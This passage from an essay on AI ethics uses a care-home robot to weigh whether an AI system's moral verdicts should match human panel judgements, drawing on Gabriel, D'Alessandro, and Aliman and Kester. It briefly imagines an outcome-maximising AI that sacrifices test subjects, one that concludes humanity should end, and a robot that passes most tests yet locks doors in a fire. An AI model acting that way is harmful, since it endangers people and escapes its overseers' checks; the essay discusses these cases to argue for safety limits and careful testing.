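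The argument works against a designer who imposes a private theory. It less clearly supports following the majority, since the 40 people who would keep the secret also have to live with a rule they reject. They may accept the rule more readily if they had a fair say in choosing it. Legitimacy therefore depends mostly on how people chose the rule, and a system that happened to match their verdicts without consulting them would have little legitimacy.

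The best argument for keeping a system's decisions close to human moral judgements is that this guards against mistakes. Moral theories often have consequences that their supporters did not foresee, and a machine may act on them before anyone notices. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, imagines a system that aims for the best total outcome and could achieve it by sacrificing many human test subjects. Nearly everyone would be horrified by this, so testing the system's verdicts against those of ordinary people would have warned its designers, provided that the test included a similar case.

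D'Alessandro also explains why designers should not be too sure of a system's moral decisions. To trust them, designers must be confident that the system's principles are correct, that training has instilled those principles, that the system applies them properly, and that it makes good approximations when it can't apply them directly. If each of these has a 90% chance of being true, and the four are independent, the chance that all are true is about 66%.

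When a system disagrees with most people about a moral question, one of them is probably mistaken, and someone should find out which before the system acts. The system may be right, since human judgement is fallible too. Disagreement is therefore useful as a warning of possible errors. Closeness to human judgement works less well as a target, because tuning a system to any test makes the test a less reliable measure of how good the system is.

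### What closeness copies

A system that follows human judgement also copies its faults. Gabriel gives three reasons why people's choices are a poor guide to what a system should do. People choose things that harm them, for example because of an addiction. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. And people who have had few opportunities learn to want little. For example, a resident who has been told all her life not to make a fuss may say that the robot doesn't need to tell anyone about her pain. If the robot then tells no one, it continues the treatment that taught her to say so.

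Designers could try to correct for this by asking what people would want if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel objects that a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. The correction also gives power to whoever makes it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes a similar point that people often rely on mental shortcuts with good results, so removing every human bias from a model would not necessarily improve its decisions. Choosing which biases to keep is itself an ethical choice. For instance, a preference for inaction makes a robot slow both to help and to meddle.

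Whole societies have been wrong about matters as serious as slavery. A system that followed majority opinion at the time would have supported slavery and treated the few people who objected as outliers. Defenders of closeness can rightly reply that people discovered the error themselves, and that the system could have changed its verdicts once they did. But a system that advises millions of people may also affect how quickly they change their minds. If it always repeats the majority's view, reformers will find it harder to win anyone over. It is safer here for the system to stay within the range of verdicts that people defend, because it can then present the minority's case as well.

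These examples rest on a general objection, which Gabriel states as the distinction between facts and values. Nobody can work out what ought to happen just by studying what people do or believe, because people could be mistaken. AI therefore can't become ethical merely by learning from people's existing choices. If 95% of the panel approved of the robot lying to residents, the manager would learn a great deal about the panel, but not whether lying to residents is right.

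Gabriel also gives the best reply, which is that designers have no direct access to what is right and in practice can align a system only with somebody's beliefs about it. A system that doesn't follow people's judgements in general will therefore follow those of a smaller group, usually the developers. The objection shows that developers should ask for other people's reasons, give them time to reconsider and keep the result open to challenge, not that developers should ignore what they think.

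### Choosing principles without agreeing on morality

Gabriel concludes that designers should stop looking for the true moral theory and look for principles that people can accept as fair while they continue to disagree. He considers three ways to find them:

- People with different outlooks may already support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.
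- People can ask what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", meaning without knowing who they are or what they believe.
- They can combine their different views by a fair procedure, such as voting after a public discussion.

The veil of ignorance helps with the case of the secret. Someone who did not know whether she would be the resident, her daughter or the nurse would probably not want the robot to report every stumble, since she might be the resident and lose her walks. She would not want it to stay silent about a head injury either. She might well choose a rule that the robot keeps such secrets unless there are signs of serious harm, and never lies to the nurse. People from both sides of the 60–40 split could accept these limits.

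Gabriel acknowledges that all three ways have difficulties. Agreement on a word such as "fairness" can hide disagreement about what it requires. Private companies wrote the largest share of the AI guidelines that seem to show a consensus, and poorer regions had little part in them. Human rights rule out some actions but often give no guidance on choosing among the rest, and people behind the veil may choose different principles for a personal assistant and for a public service. A procedure for combining views can also produce inconsistent results, as with the vote on Walter's door. These difficulties are reasons to prefer modest principles, because people are more likely to agree on what a robot must never do than on the best thing for it to do.

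Aliman and Kester take a more descriptive approach, which they call augmented utilitarianism. It is a framework for writing down whatever moral outlook a society has in a form that a machine can use, and despite its name, it does not require anyone to maximise happiness. Classical utilitarianism scores only the consequences for those affected, whereas this framework can also include who acts, what they do and who is judging. For example, it could record that people in one town mind a robot reading a resident's diary more than a nurse doing so, even if nothing bad follows in either case.

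They expect any such model to be wrong in places because moral knowledge is fallible. The model must therefore be easy to update, and people should keep revising it as they see how the system behaves. This is an advantage over a theory fixed in advance. This approach also fits the evidence that people's judgements depend on who is acting, which a score based only on outcomes would not reflect.

The weakness is that the framework can describe a morality accurately even when that morality is bad. It flags formal inconsistencies, but a prejudice can be consistent. If most people in a town thought that residents with dementia should have no say in anything, a faithful model would include that view, and the robot would act on it. Aliman and Kester could reply that their framework is only an interface and that society must choose the moral outlook. That is a fair description of its role, but whoever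 decides to let a machine act on the outlook needs a reason to think it is good enough, and has to look outside the framework for that reason.

Frequent updates also have a drawback, as with the rules for Ilse's door. If the robot updated its rules every month to match the latest survey, a resident who told it a secret in March might find in April that it no longer kept such secrets. The home should apply any change only to what residents say afterwards.

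### When moral and safe come apart

D'Alessandro argues that good morals do not guarantee that a system is safe, and that a system can be safe without them. A rude and dishonest chatbot is safe if only a few researchers can talk to it and they know to ignore its insults. A system can also follow a respectable moral theory perfectly and still do terrible harm, like the one that sacrifices test subjects. He argues that even systems built on deontology, the family of theories that judge actions by rules and duties, need not be especially safe, although many of these theories include strong rules against harming people.

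Where the two conflict, he gives four reasons for putting safety first:

- Safety measures are usually reversible, while the worst harms, such as human extinction, are not.
- What is morally best may not be best once people take all their other reasons into account.
- There may be no objective moral truths at all, but people certainly have reasons to protect their own future.
- People may owe a loyalty to humanity. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought that we would be right to resist them.

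D'Alessandro argues that a system can count as morally aligned and still do unjustified harm, because it may follow a popular theory that is false. Even if the theory were true, nobody could be sure that the system had applied it correctly. If a system concluded that humanity should end, it would be at least as reasonable to doubt the system as to doubt our own judgement.

D'Alessandro argues for putting safety first when there is a serious risk of catastrophe, and he explicitly does not claim that safety always outweighs morality. His argument therefore doesn't show that the care home should report every fall. It also still requires moral judgement, because he counts behaviour as safe if it does not "unduly" harm or endanger people. Deciding what is undue is a value judgement, as is deciding what risk is tolerable. But people can discuss that judgement calmly in advance, and it covers far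 fewer questions than a whole morality.

The distinction matters for testing because a system can match people's verdicts in every case testers think of and still be dangerous in others. Gabriel notes that it is hard to learn what people prefer in situations they rarely encounter, such as emergencies, although these situations can matter most. If 99 of the manager's 100 questions are about manners and secrets and one is about a fire, a robot could reach 99% agreement and still lock the doors during the fire.

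### What the home could put in the contract

For grave harms, the home should rely on limits. Residents, relatives and staff would agree on a short list of things the robot must never do and things it must always do, regardless of survey results about a particular case. For example, the robot must not lie to a nurse who asks about a resident's health, and it must call for help if a resident shows signs of a serious injury. Testers can check these limits one at a time with the methods described earlier.

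Within the limits, the robot may give any verdict that people can defend, but it must give the same verdict when only the wording changes. Testers could write 300 different situations, describe each in two equivalent ways, and let the robot answer in its own words. If its decision is the same in every pair, wording probably changes it in fewer than 1% of cases, by the same arithmetic as for the 30,000 handovers. A second set of tests would change one relevant fact, such as a bump on the head, to see whether the robot responds to facts that people consider important.

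Disagreement with a large majority of the panel would serve only as a reason to investigate. Whenever at least 90 of the 100 panel members give one verdict and the robot gives another, the manager investigates before the robot goes into use. She will sometimes find a fault in the robot and sometimes a prejudice in the panel. The 60–40 split over the secret would not trigger an investigation.

The home would still have to decide what the robot should do with the secret. It could ask each new resident whom the robot may tell about a fall that seems to have caused no injury. If a resident named her sister, then after such a fall the robot would tell the resident that it won't go to the nurse unless she gets a headache or feels sick, and ask whether it may ring her sister in the morning.
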